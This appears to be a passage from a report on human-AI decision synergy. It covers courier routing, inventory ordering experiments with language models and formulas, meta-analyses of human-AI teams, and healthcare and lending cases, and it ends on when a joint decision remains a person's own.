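Experience made almost no difference to the typical route, but it helped couriers avoid very slow ones. The average extra time was 83% for the more experienced couriers and 125% for the others.

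Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul found no sign that the couriers were avoiding traffic jams missing from the model. If they had been, the routes that looked slow on paper should have gone faster than predicted. The data showed no such relationship, and the typical route took 51% longer than its own prediction. This is a sensible way to tell informed deviations from bad ones, but it works only for knowledge that saves time on the road. The researchers had no details about customers or parcels, so a detour made because a shop opened at ten would look like a mistake.

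The estimate of 54% extra time is probably too high, because nobody drove the computed routes and their times are only predictions. The model predicted travel and parcel handover as a single time, and its predictions were too low mostly on short trips, where handover takes up more of the total. A program that minimizes predicted time will also tend to choose trips that the model has underestimated. Even so, the gap on longer routes is so large that deviating probably did slow the couriers down. A trial would be needed to measure by how much.

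Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul suggest showing couriers only two or three good options for the next stop, which would leave them some choice but rule out the worst options. They also suggest that planners avoid long trips between stops, because couriers won't make them. This second suggestion is closer to Alibaba's solution and carries the same risk. A planner that simply copied the Shanghai couriers would learn to send everyone to the nearest stop.

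### Habits in the data

Sometimes the records are false. In *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It*, Arora, Choudhary and Kireyev (2024) studied drivers who marked deliveries as failed without attempting them. Their data cover 3.4 million parcels and include over 135 million location records from drivers' phones. According to Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, drivers did this because earlier attempts at the address had failed, the customer was unlikely to complain, or the delivery would probably succeed the next day. A planner trained on such records might learn that a customer is never at home in the afternoon, when in fact no driver had gone there. A company with similar location data could check whether a driver had been near the address before treating a failed delivery as information about the customer.

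Location records are less useful for explaining a detour. In *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), food couriers told interviewers that most odd-looking routes came from blocked roads and other unexpected problems, though one admitted that some couriers took on too many orders at once. Customers saw only the detour on a map, and one concluded that couriers were "always trying to game the system". A planner that has only the same location data can't distinguish between these causes either. Couriers have an interest in giving the innocent explanation, so the interviews don't show how common each cause is.

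A deviation can also be good for the driver and bad for the company. *Algorithm Aversion*, a field study of a large ridesharing platform, found that drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go if it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time, or with what other drivers were doing. It also notes that algorithms designed to benefit a whole system can conflict with the interests of the people who use them. Drivers may therefore have been right to ignore the advice even if this hurt the platform. In that case, a system that learned from their choices would learn to serve the drivers' interests rather than the platform's.

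Asking workers why they deviate from a plan is one way to avoid learning the wrong lesson. *Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes* (2025) draws on a survey of about 20 delivery riders in and around Bengaluru, India. The researchers turned some of the riders' problems into questions for a language model, which checked whether each part of a planned route crossed water, a railway, a pedestrian area or a park. This method uses the riders' knowledge without copying their routes, but it misses anything they didn't mention.

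Companies can also use drivers' habits to make forecasts without instructing drivers to follow those habits. *When to Match* (2026), a study of when to assign orders to drivers, includes a model that learns from real deliveries how long drivers take, without specifying the sequence of their stops. If drivers take a slow route, the model can allow for the delay without recommending that route to anyone else.

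Workers might also make fewer bad overrides if they knew what the algorithm takes into account. In experiments on predicting demand, described in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, people gave an algorithm's advice much the same weight whether or not they had useful information of their own. Telling them which inputs the algorithm considered helped them judge when to depart from it. Similarly, drivers who knew that their route planner allowed for rush-hour traffic but not for parking could better judge which detours were worth making.

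A delivery company could test whether a learned habit is worth keeping by running a trial like the one Alibaba ran for packing boxes. It could randomly assign some vans a route based on drivers' past choices and others the quickest computed route, and let drivers depart from either. It would need to count failed deliveries and complaints as well as hours, because a driver who waits for a shop to open loses time but delivers the parcel.

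## Stock ordering: formula, language model and planner

In many companies, a formula suggests how much stock to order and a planner can change the quantity. Researchers have added a language model to this arrangement. In a classroom experiment, people who worked with the model did better than people alone or the AI alone. But the formula they started from was weak, and much of what people added may have made up for its faults.

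### How much to order

Suppose a shop sells about 100 units of a product a week, with a standard deviation of 25. Each sale earns $4, and each unit left at the end of the week costs $1 to keep. Customers who find the shelf empty go elsewhere. If p is the profit on a sale and h the cost of holding a unit, it is worth stocking one more unit as long as

p × (chance that demand exceeds the stock) > h × (chance that it doesn't)

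The two sides are equal when the chance of having enough stock is p/(p + h), which is called the critical fractile. Here it is 4/5, so the shop should have enough in 80% of weeks. If demand follows a bell curve, it needs to stock 100 + 0.84 × 25 = 121 units. For a product that earns $19 a sale, the critical fractile is 95% and the shop needs 141 units.

That is the answer if deliveries arrive at once. If they take four weeks, the shop needs a target, called a base-stock level, for the total stock on the shelf and on the way. The target has to cover five weeks of demand, which averages 500 units. The standard deviation rises only to 56, because weeks of high and low demand partly cancel out, so the target is 500 + 0.84 × 56 = 547. A shop with 60 units on the shelf and 400 on the way would order 87.

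*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this kind that also caps each order, at about 141 units in this example. The formula gives all past weeks equal weight, so it reacts slowly if demand suddenly doubles. It ignores seasonal changes in demand and relies on the supplier's promised delivery time. It also keeps counting a lost shipment as stock on the way. If 100 of the 400 units were lost, the shop would still order 87, although it would be 187 short of its target.

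### When planners change the forecast

Planners often intervene one step earlier, by changing the sales forecast behind the order. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with what customers later bought. In three of the companies, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy.

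A planner usually needs a reason to make a large change, such as a coming promotion, but may make a small one just because last week's sales looked high. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, shows how often planners at least moved the forecast in the right direction. Large changes here are those above the median size.

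| | Small increase | Large increase | Small cut | Large cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers | 55% | 74% | 63% | 79% |
| One retailer | 36% | 61% | 77% | 82% |

The retailer's planners did worse than chance when they slightly raised a forecast. They also raised forecasts too far. Their increases roughly doubled the typical error, from 21% to 43%, while their cuts reduced it from 25% to 21%. This looks like optimism, and the sales and marketing staff who usually attended the meetings that settled the final figure may have contributed to it.

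A later analysis of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies is less favourable to planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, found that planners' adjustments to the software's forecasts typically helped for only just over half of products. They found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, which is the usual reason for allowing adjustments. Planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

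### Overrides at a car-parts chain

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured profit in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, which is useful because better forecasts don't always earn more money. They worked with an American retailer of replacement car parts, whose algorithm forecast each part's sales in each store and recommended removing slow sellers from the shelves. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The researchers randomly assigned stores to follow either the buyers' decisions or the algorithm's recommendations. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

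Following the buyers' overrides instead of the algorithm lowered profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market. The algorithm had little sales history for these parts, partly because dealerships handle most repairs while a car is under warranty. But the dealerships buy from the same manufacturers as the retailer, so the buyers could ask those manufacturers what was selling. Most parts in the trial were older and had a sales history the algorithm could use, and the buyers' overrides lowered profitability on those parts.

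The buyers and the algorithm together earned less than the algorithm alone, so they did not achieve synergy overall. A company that accepted overrides only on new parts might well have achieved it.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), describes a second experiment, at a spare-parts chain, in which people had a different role. Merchants could change the forecast, but an algorithm still turned it into a stocking decision. Profit was 4.92% higher than with automation alone. It may be best for people to correct the inputs and leave the arithmetic to the algorithm, but neither experiment compared the two roles directly.

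According to the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, the merchants changed about 80% of the forecasts for established products, with no measurable effect on accuracy. For new products, their changes cut the average squared error by 61%.

### A language model with a formula

A language model might notice some of what planners are supposed to notice. To test this, Baek and colleagues built InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 ordering problems. Of these, 720 use invented demand with patterns such as a sudden jump or a slow decline. The other 600 use the 2019 sales of 200 products from the fashion retailer H&M, along with dates and product descriptions that the formula can't use. Each problem starts with no stock and five weeks of past demand, then runs for about 50 more weeks.

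The score is the profit divided by what the shop would have earned by serving every customer with no stock left over. InventoryBench's *Leaderboard* counts a loss as zero. A score of 1 is often impossible, because a shop that starts with no stock and waits four weeks for its first delivery has to turn customers away.

The next table gives the results for Gemini 3 Flash, a small, fast model from Google. *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the figures for invented and real demand from the published results, and the averages for each delivery time combine the two.

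| Method | Immediate delivery | Four-week delivery | Unpredictable delivery | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.751 | 0.429 | 0.154 | 0.445 |
| Language model alone | 0.785 | 0.346 | 0.353 | 0.494 |
| Model forecasts, formula orders | 0.820 | 0.442 | 0.241 | 0.501 |
| Formula recommends, model orders | 0.796 | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.538 |

When deliveries were predictable, the best method was to let the model forecast and the formula calculate the order, much as in the second car-parts experiment. This reversed when deliveries were unpredictable, because about 30% of those orders never arrived and the formula could not account for this. In one problem, the formula gave an order of zero for a strap top because it counted 936 units as on the way. Gemini worked out that several shipments were lost, estimated the usable stock at 390 units and ordered 210.

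Like human planners, the model also overreacted to a single week's sales. In a problem where demand stayed around 100, Gemini raised its estimate of the average to at least 130 after one week's sales of 145. Sales in the next two weeks were 115 and 89. Its orders also changed little with costs. As the critical fractile rose from 50% to 95%, the share of weeks with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% under the formula. With the model alone, that share was about three quarters whatever the costs were.

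The benefit of combining the formula with a language model depends on the model. Grok 4.1 Fast also did best when it saw the formula's recommendation and made the final decision. GPT-5 Mini scored about 0.46 with or without the formula, apparently because it tended to ignore the recommendation.

### Adding a person

Baek and colleagues then ran a preregistered classroom experiment in which 69 participants played an ordering game with up to three products. Swimwear arrived at once and blazers after one period. Trousers also took one period, but a quarter of the orders never arrived. Each participant worked under a different arrangement for each product, in a random order. The researchers also ran the formula and the language model on the same products without people.

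| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person orders after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model orders after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| The same model orders, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person orders after seeing the model's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |

People who saw the model's recommendation and reasoning did better than both people with only the formula and the same AI on its own, and both differences were highly significant. The gain over the better of these two alternatives was about 10%, which makes this one of the few experiments in which people and AI achieved synergy. However, nobody in the experiment ordered without any help. Baek and colleagues gave the "person alone" group the formula because many companies already work this way.

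Guidance worked much worse than control. People who made each order could read the model's reasons, accept most of its recommendation and change the number, while those who gave guidance had to wait for the next pause and put the correction into words. One participant told the model to "make way more generous orders", which left the model to decide how much more and for how long. A sensible instruction could also be out of date before the next pause.

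These explanations are plausible, but the experiment changed several things at once. People who gave guidance did so less often, couldn't enter a number and didn't have the final say. Letting them comment every period might have closed much of the gap. Baek and colleagues accept that a stronger model or a better way of giving instructions could reduce or even reverse it. The guided model also scored slightly lower than the model without guidance, though this could be chance.

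The researchers compared people's orders with the model's recommendations to see what people were correcting. For the trousers, people ordered more than the model recommended in later periods, when it sometimes failed to detect that shipments were missing. They ordered fewer blazers than it recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. They also reacted more strongly than the model to sudden jumps in demand. The guidance messages mention the same issues, and one warns that "in-transit inventory is inaccurate".

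People were therefore doing the same kind of reasoning as the language model and catching some of what it missed. That can produce synergy if their mistakes don't overlap too much with the model's. But a better model would leave them less to catch. The car-parts buyers, by contrast, had information from manufacturers that reasoning could not replace.

### Did individuals gain?

A higher average doesn't prove that any individual achieved synergy. Suppose an AI scores 50, and half of a group would score 40 alone and the other half 60. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the group averages 55. That beats the 50 that the AI and the unaided group each average, but nobody has scored higher than the better of their own unaided score and the AI's.

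The direct way to check would be to have everyone play the same product with and without the language model, but a second attempt wouldn't be a fresh one. Baek and colleagues found a way to compare different people instead. Let a be the better of a person's score without the model and the AI's own score, and let b be the person's score with the model. For any score t,

share of people with b > a ≥ (share with a ≤ t) − (share with b ≤ t)

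For example, suppose a is 0.5 or less for 80% of people, but only 30% score 0.5 or less with the model. Then 70% score above 0.5 with the model, but only 20% have an a above 0.5, so at least 50% must have gained. The researchers tried every value of t and kept the highest result.

By this method, at least 60% of people achieved synergy with the swimwear, 30% with the blazer and 36% with the trousers. The proof is sound, but the estimates are less reliable than they look because the method counts luck as a gain. The language model's score varies between runs, and the method uses its average over 100 runs. Someone who copied all of its recommendations would beat that average about half the time. For the blazer, 70% of people without the model scored no higher than its average. If everyone with the model had copied it, the lower bound would still have been around 70 − 50 = 20%.

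Small groups make this worse. Each combination of product and arrangement had only about 21 people, and the largest gap between two groups of that size will almost always be above zero even if the groups don't really differ. Confidence intervals that exclude zero, as all three do here, are therefore weak evidence.

The average difference between b and a is a better guide, because good and bad luck in copying the AI cancel out. It was clearly positive for the swimwear, at 0.048. It was −0.012 for the blazer and 0.022 for the trousers, and either could be due to chance. So there is good evidence that individuals achieved synergy only for the swimwear. The swimwear had immediate delivery and no lost orders, which suggests that its gain did not come mainly from spotting missing shipments.

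### A better formula

A more serious problem is that the formula in the experiment was easy to beat. SabreAgent, which Liu and colleagues built at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, doesn't use a language model while ordering. It scores 0.631 on InventoryBench, compared with 0.538 for the best method that Baek and colleagues tested. Even one fixed stock target per problem, chosen with hindsight, would have scored 0.589. Liu and colleagues had some information about the benchmark during development, so 0.631 may be slightly too high, but the gap is large.

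Most of the improvement comes from better calculation. The old formula includes demand from every customer who will come before the next order arrives. If the shelf is going to be empty for two weeks, about 200 of those customers will leave without buying, and the incoming stock won't be needed for them. The formula therefore orders too much. SabreAgent simulates the coming weeks and subtracts only the sales that the shop could make.

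It also finds lost orders by bookkeeping:

units that survived from the last order = units on the way now − units on the way before + units that arrived

Suppose 300 units were on the way, the shop ordered another 100, and 80 arrived. There should now be 320 on the way. If the benchmark's records show 220, the latest order is lost. This check wouldn't have worked in the classroom game, which kept counting lost orders as stock on the way. But trousers that hadn't arrived after one period never would, so a simple rule for writing off late orders would have caught the problem without a person or a language model.

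SabreAgent uses a language model only before the ordering starts. The model turned each product's description into a likely seasonal pattern, so the system would expect winter coats to sell in winter. It also proposed the type of ordering rule for unpredictable deliveries. Without either contribution, the system still scores 0.618. Liu and colleagues also let the same model adjust the finished system's orders every week on a sample of 124 problems. This clearly helped only with real products whose deliveries were unpredictable.

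Other researchers have also had language models write the ordering rule instead of placing orders. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol produced a formula that, like SabreAgent, accounts for lost sales when it projects future stock. The formula also increases the order when that projection is uncertain.

Nobody has tested whether people can improve on SabreAgent's orders. They would have fewer obvious errors to correct than the classroom participants did, and Gemini 3 Flash and the other models in the original benchmark are now well behind the best models. But running a shop involves more than choosing weekly order quantities. *MerchantBench* gave eight language models a simulated online shop to run for a year, including managing its suppliers and cash. The best model finished with 27.3% of the average net assets that human participants achieved. People may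 have more to contribute to these wider decisions than to the size of each order.

The classroom game also differs from a planner's job in ways that could shift the results in either direction. It was anonymous and didn't affect grades, so participants had little reason to try hard, and a professional might do better. Participants also learned how many customers had come even when stock had run out. Real shops often have no record of those customers, though staff may remember them asking.

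But participants could give one product their full attention, while a planner may be responsible for thousands. No retailer could have someone read a language model's reasoning for every product every week. The second car-parts experiment suggests this wouldn't be necessary. The 20% of products with the highest margins accounted for 97% of the net gain from human adjustments, and the adjustments slightly reduced profit on some low-margin products. A company could reserve its planners' time for valuable or new products and let the formula order the rest.

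## What hundreds of experiments show, and what the cases share

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can help show whether the synergy in a classroom ordering game is typical of experiments with people and AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment had scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people performed better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone.

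Their *AutoAnalysis* of October 2026 covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Both reviews report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

| | 2024 review | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
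| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results with an AI-alone score | 370 of 370 | 171 of 1,955 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The negative synergy figures mean that, on average, a person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

The two reviews don't show that synergy is becoming rarer. Their confidence intervals overlap, they cover different tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that leaving out eight unusual experiments of the 54 with an AI-alone score changes the estimate from −0.35 to −0.20. The results also vary widely. In both reviews, over 90% of the variation in synergy comes from real differences between experiments and the rest from chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or warehouse.

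### Who is better alone

In the 2024 review, the strongest predictor of synergy was whether the person or the AI did better alone. The pair beat people by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. In over 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

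That may be true, but the same pattern can appear even if it isn't. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the person scored 80, the AI 85 and the pair about 83, because the person usually kept their own answer. If the person scores 85 and the AI 80, and the person's habits stay the same, the pair gets 85.4, slightly more than the person alone. The loss becomes a gain even though the person is no better at telling good advice from bad. People who seldom change their answers stay close to their own score, which is a problem only if the AI's score is higher.

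Synergy also varied with the kind of task. It averaged −0.27 when people chose between fixed options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, though the second figure could be due to chance. About 85% of the results came from choices between fixed options, according to the preprint by Vaccaro and colleagues. Most decisions in medicine and lending are also choices between fixed options, so the more encouraging result for creative tasks is of limited use there.

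### Dividing the work

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review assigned them separate parts in advance. Those three showed an average synergy of 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

*AutoAnalysis* provides somewhat better evidence. Experiments that divided the work had more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.031 isn't very strong evidence. Experimenters may also have divided the work mainly in tasks that were easy to divide. The researchers therefore treat this as an idea for future experiments.

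AI agents did nearly all the work for *AutoAnalysis*, including screening 15,495 records and extracting the numbers. A model from another company rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. These checks were small and could easily have missed some errors. A more serious limitation is that the review includes only peer-reviewed experiments. Peer review takes time, so many of the AI systems tested are presumably well behind today's best.

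### Did people have a chance to learn?

The main objection to these averages is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn how to use the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave this feedback in any condition. The table shows average synergy with and without feedback, with 95% intervals.

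| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Only where the AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The second row makes sense because an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people need to see some outcomes before they can tell which explanations to distrust. This might also be why explanations made no overall difference in the 2024 review.

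However, the evidence is thin. Only 24 results combined feedback with explanations, and the interval for them includes zero. The other 74 results with feedback came from conditions without explanations, where feedback made no clear difference. None of the studies compared people who got feedback with similar people who didn't, so the difference may come from the tasks. Experimenters can most easily give feedback on tasks where the right answer is quick and clear, and such tasks may suit people better anyway. The pattern remained when Berger and colleagues checked whether other known features of the studies explained it, but they agree that only an experiment could establish the cause.

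Learning also doesn't necessarily lead to synergy. In three studies with records of each case, participants who had useful signals came to agree more over time with an AI that outperformed them. That reduces the loss, but people who learn to copy the AI can only match it, and to do better they have to learn where it goes wrong.

Many workplaces couldn't provide good feedback even if it helped. A stock planner sees the next week's sales, but someone who reads mammograms may not learn of a missed cancer for three years, and a loan officer never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

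### Questions without a findable answer

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make a more basic criticism in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They examined 46 studies of decisions with AI. In 39 of them, participants could not be sure of the right answer. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice.

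One of their examples is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book a flight after an AI predicts whether it will be late. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. Suppose the AI flags 80% of late flights and clears 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a flagged flight has an 80% chance of being late. If one flight in ten is late, that chance is only 31%, and someone who thinks booking a late flight is as bad as missing out on a punctual one should still book. Participants who don't know how often flights are late may therefore make the wrong choice even if their reasoning is sound.

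Fourteen of the 39 studies also paid everyone the same however well they did, which gave participants little reason to think hard.

This criticism weakens the explanations more than the scores. If a pair scored below the AI, the gap is real, but researchers can't simply attribute it to a human bias. Missing information doesn't account for all of the gap either, because a participant who knew that the AI was more accurate could have matched it by copying every answer.

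### Reviews of healthcare

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) mapped 140 studies from 2015 to 2025. Of these, 121 reported positive results, but a positive result could mean that staff liked the system or that it saved time. Of the 88 studies of diagnosis, 67 compared people with and without AI, and only 36 of those also tested the AI alone. Four of the 26 studies of treatment and planning measured how patients fared. The review also cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which AI could improve clinicians' performance but synergy was uncommon.

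The pooled evidence on language models is still too sparse to be useful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten suitable studies up to June 2025. Two of them measured accuracy comparably, and their combined results suggest that clinicians are right 1.59 times as often with a model as without one. The interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so accuracy could be much lower or much higher with a model.

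Single trials are more informative. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians working on written kidney cases named the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so the clinicians gained about half of what they could have gained by copying the AI. Automation bias can't explain the shortfall, because the AI rarely led anyone to abandon a right answer.

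Results are better when a statistical method combines the judgements of people and AI than when a person has to weigh the AI's advice. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of several people and several AI systems produced the most reliable diagnoses of written cases, because people and AI made different mistakes. Berger and colleagues likewise describe synergy as well documented for this way of combining independent judgements.

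### The cases side by side

The next table applies the same questions to the main cases from healthcare, finance and logistics.

| Case | Arrangement | Stronger alone | AI tested alone? | Result together | What the person added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, Stockholm | AI votes, radiologists settle disagreements | Depends on the cost of a false alarm | Yes | More cancers found than by the AI alone, but more recalls | About 15 more cancers |
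| Breast screening, MASAI | AI sorts and marks scans | Unknown | No | Augmentation | Not measured separately |
| Breast screening, London | AI replaces the second reader | AI on sensitivity, first reader on specificity | Yes, in a related study | No worse than two readers | Dismissed many false alarms and some cancers |
| Chest X-rays | Radiologist sees the AI's probability | AI | Yes | No average gain | Knowledge of the patient's history |
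| Colorectal endoscopy | Doctor answers, sees the AI's answer, answers again | Doctors | Yes | Synergy | Caught AI mistakes on the same video |
| Written diagnosis cases, Stanford-led trial | Doctor consults a language model | AI | Yes | Augmentation only | Nothing measurable beyond the AI |
| Kenyan clinics | AI interrupts the clinician | Unknown | No | Fewer errors in notes, no proven health benefit | Examination of the patient |
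| g-AMIE | AI interviews and drafts, doctor approves | AI, at diagnosis | Yes | Edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved | Removed invented details |
| Supplier credit | Supplier adjusts the recommended limit | Unknown | No | Less late payment | Private knowledge of customers |
| Business loans in China | Officer sets the final terms | Unknown | Estimated only | Slightly more profit | Impressions from an interview |
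| Loan applications with the AI's reasons | Evaluator can override | Probably the AI | Yes | Synergy | Noticed reasons that contradicted the recommendation |
| Share-price forecasts | A model weighs both forecasts | AI | Yes | Synergy in most years | Knowledge of unusual companies |
| Packing boxes | AI plans for workers' likely changes | Not comparable | No | Faster packing | The packing itself |
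| Removing slow-selling car parts | Buyers override the algorithm | Unknown | Yes | Less profit than the AI alone | News from manufacturers |
| Classroom stock ordering | Person orders after seeing the AI's recommendation | About equal | Yes | Synergy | Allowed for lost orders and seasons |

Four explanations could account for the differences: relative skill, different information, division of work and feedback.

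Relative skill is consistent with the results in many of the cases. The endoscopists were better than their AI and achieved synergy, while the doctors in the Stanford-led trial were worse than theirs and didn't. In a study of heart traces that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians improved from 59% to 66% but remained behind an AI that scored 70%. The share-price forecasts are a clear exception. Most analysts were less accurate than the AI, but their forecasts improved the result once a model set their weight. So people who are less accurate than an AI can still improve its answers, but letting them choose freely between their own answer and the AI's is riskier.

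More of what people added came from having different information from the AI. Amin and colleagues give an example of how valuable this can be. In it, one person in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI, using unrelated evidence, each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is about 6.5%. If both have examined the patient and both flag it, the chance is 83%, which could justify a risky treatment that one flag alone could not.

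People with extra information also need some way to recognise the cases in which it matters. The radiologists who saw patients' histories still gained nothing on average from the AI, and the London arbitrators dismissed real cancers, probably in part because of earlier scans. The car-parts buyers made good use of what they had heard from manufacturers, but they also overrode the algorithm on older parts, where they had no special knowledge. The loan evaluators could tell when their information mattered, because a recommendation that contradicted the reasons given for it stood out.

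Dividing the work can solve this problem by limiting the person's influence to such cases. The car-parts chain, for example, could accept overrides only on new parts. But the person and the AI each have to get the tasks they are better at. In Google's g-AMIE study, the reviewing doctors had the final say on diagnosis, although they were better at checking the notes.

We can't tell from the cases how much feedback matters, because few of them varied it. After each period, the stock-ordering players saw how many customers had come, and they achieved synergy. Clinicians coached at the Kenyan clinics learned whether their work had met the AI's criteria, but not whether the patient recovered. People may learn little from experience alone. The Shanghai couriers drove their routes every day but never found out how long another route would have taken, and the more experienced couriers typically chose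 routes just as slow as those of their less experienced colleagues.

On this evidence, the best reason to expect a person to add something is that they have different information from the AI, and dividing the work is the most promising way to benefit from it. Relative skill is a useful warning sign. Feedback is worth testing properly, and adding it to many of these experiments would take little extra work.

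### What happens as AI improves

If people keep using AI as they do now, improvements in AI will make synergy harder to achieve. Amin and colleagues model this by treating knowledge as a collection of clues, some held only by the person, some only by the AI, and a few by both. The person treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence and so counts the shared clues twice, which is one of the mistakes the radiologists made with chest X-rays.

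Suppose a person has four equally useful clues about the value of a house, and a quarter of the AI's clues are among these four. Working alone, the person has an average squared error of 100, and doubling the number of clues halves that error.

| AI's clues | Shared with the person | Error of AI alone | Error of a person who double-counts | Error with perfect use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 100 | 63 | 57 |
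| 8 | 2 | 50 | 44 | 40 |
| 12 | 3 | 33 | 34 | 31 |
| 16 | 4 | 25 | 28 | 25 |

The person with AI keeps improving, but the AI alone improves faster and overtakes the pair at around 12 clues. In the last row, the AI has all the information the person has, so even perfect use of both would add nothing.

The best arrangement as the AI improves depends on the overlap. If the overlap is low, the pair is best at first and the AI alone is best later. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes the person worse, so the person should work alone until the AI improves. If it is high, the pair is never best, and the decision should pass straight from the person to the AI. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the best option unless people learn to use AI better.

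That conclusion assumes that the AI keeps gaining the person's knowledge. In the example, the AI overtakes the pair only after it has more than half of the person's clues. If at least half of them, such as the smell of damp in the house, were out of its reach, the pair would stay ahead by the same arithmetic, however much else the AI learned. The outcome in a given job therefore depends largely on how much of the worker's knowledge will remain unavailable to an AI. Language models have already reduced that amount considerably by reading notes and conducting interviews, and better sensors could reduce it further.

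Real people also give the AI's answers too little weight. The model leaves out this tendency, which does more harm as the AI improves. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors using a version of GPT-4 scored five to eight points below the AI alone, if the AI's score is the 90% given in the paper's abstract. The kidney clinicians scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. The two trials used different cases and scoring, so they don't establish a trend, but the larger gap is what one would expect if AI improved and people's willingness to follow it didn't.

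### When a less accurate pair is worth having

An organisation might still prefer a pair that makes more mistakes than the AI alone, because average accuracy leaves out some things that matter.

A pair that is wrong slightly more often than the AI alone may still be preferable if it avoids very large mistakes, as the combined share-price forecasts mostly did. A pair may also cope better when conditions change. Suppose an AI lender misjudges 5% of applications in a normal year and a pair misjudges 6%, but in a crisis the figures are 30% and 15%. The pair makes fewer mistakes overall if more than one year in 16 is a crisis. This only works if the people keep their skills and notice that something has changed, which is far from certain if they have spent years approving an AI's decisions. Having people decide a random sample of cases without the AI might provide much of the same protection at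 less cost.

People may also contribute more than accuracy. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists contextual understanding, ethical judgement and accountability among people's strengths. Some of these have little to do with choosing the answer. If patients want a person to explain a diagnosis and listen to their worries, a doctor can do that without being able to change the diagnosis. A hospital that let doctors override a much better AI just to provide this comfort would accept many avoidable errors. If the kidney trial's results carried over to real patients, it would lose about 20 correct diagnoses in every 100 cases.

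Accountability is harder to separate from the decision, because it seems unfair to hold doctors responsible for a diagnosis they had no power to change.

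## Where a person's judgement ends and the machine's begins

Having the power to change a decision is part of what makes it a person's own, but it may not be enough. A doctor can approve an AI's plan without thinking about the patient. Courts apply their own tests of who made a decision. A more basic question is when a joint decision still expresses the person's judgement, and three criteria seem reasonable:

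- Difference: the decision would have been different if the person had judged otherwise.
- Reasons: the person can give the reasons for it.
- Refusal: the person could in practice have refused to go along with the AI.

### Three people and three criteria

A radiologist sees the AI's score before opening a mammogram, then recalls the woman for more tests. All three criteria seem to hold: the hospital would have sent her home if the radiologist had judged the scan normal, the radiologist can point to something on the image, and the radiologist was free to disagree with the score.

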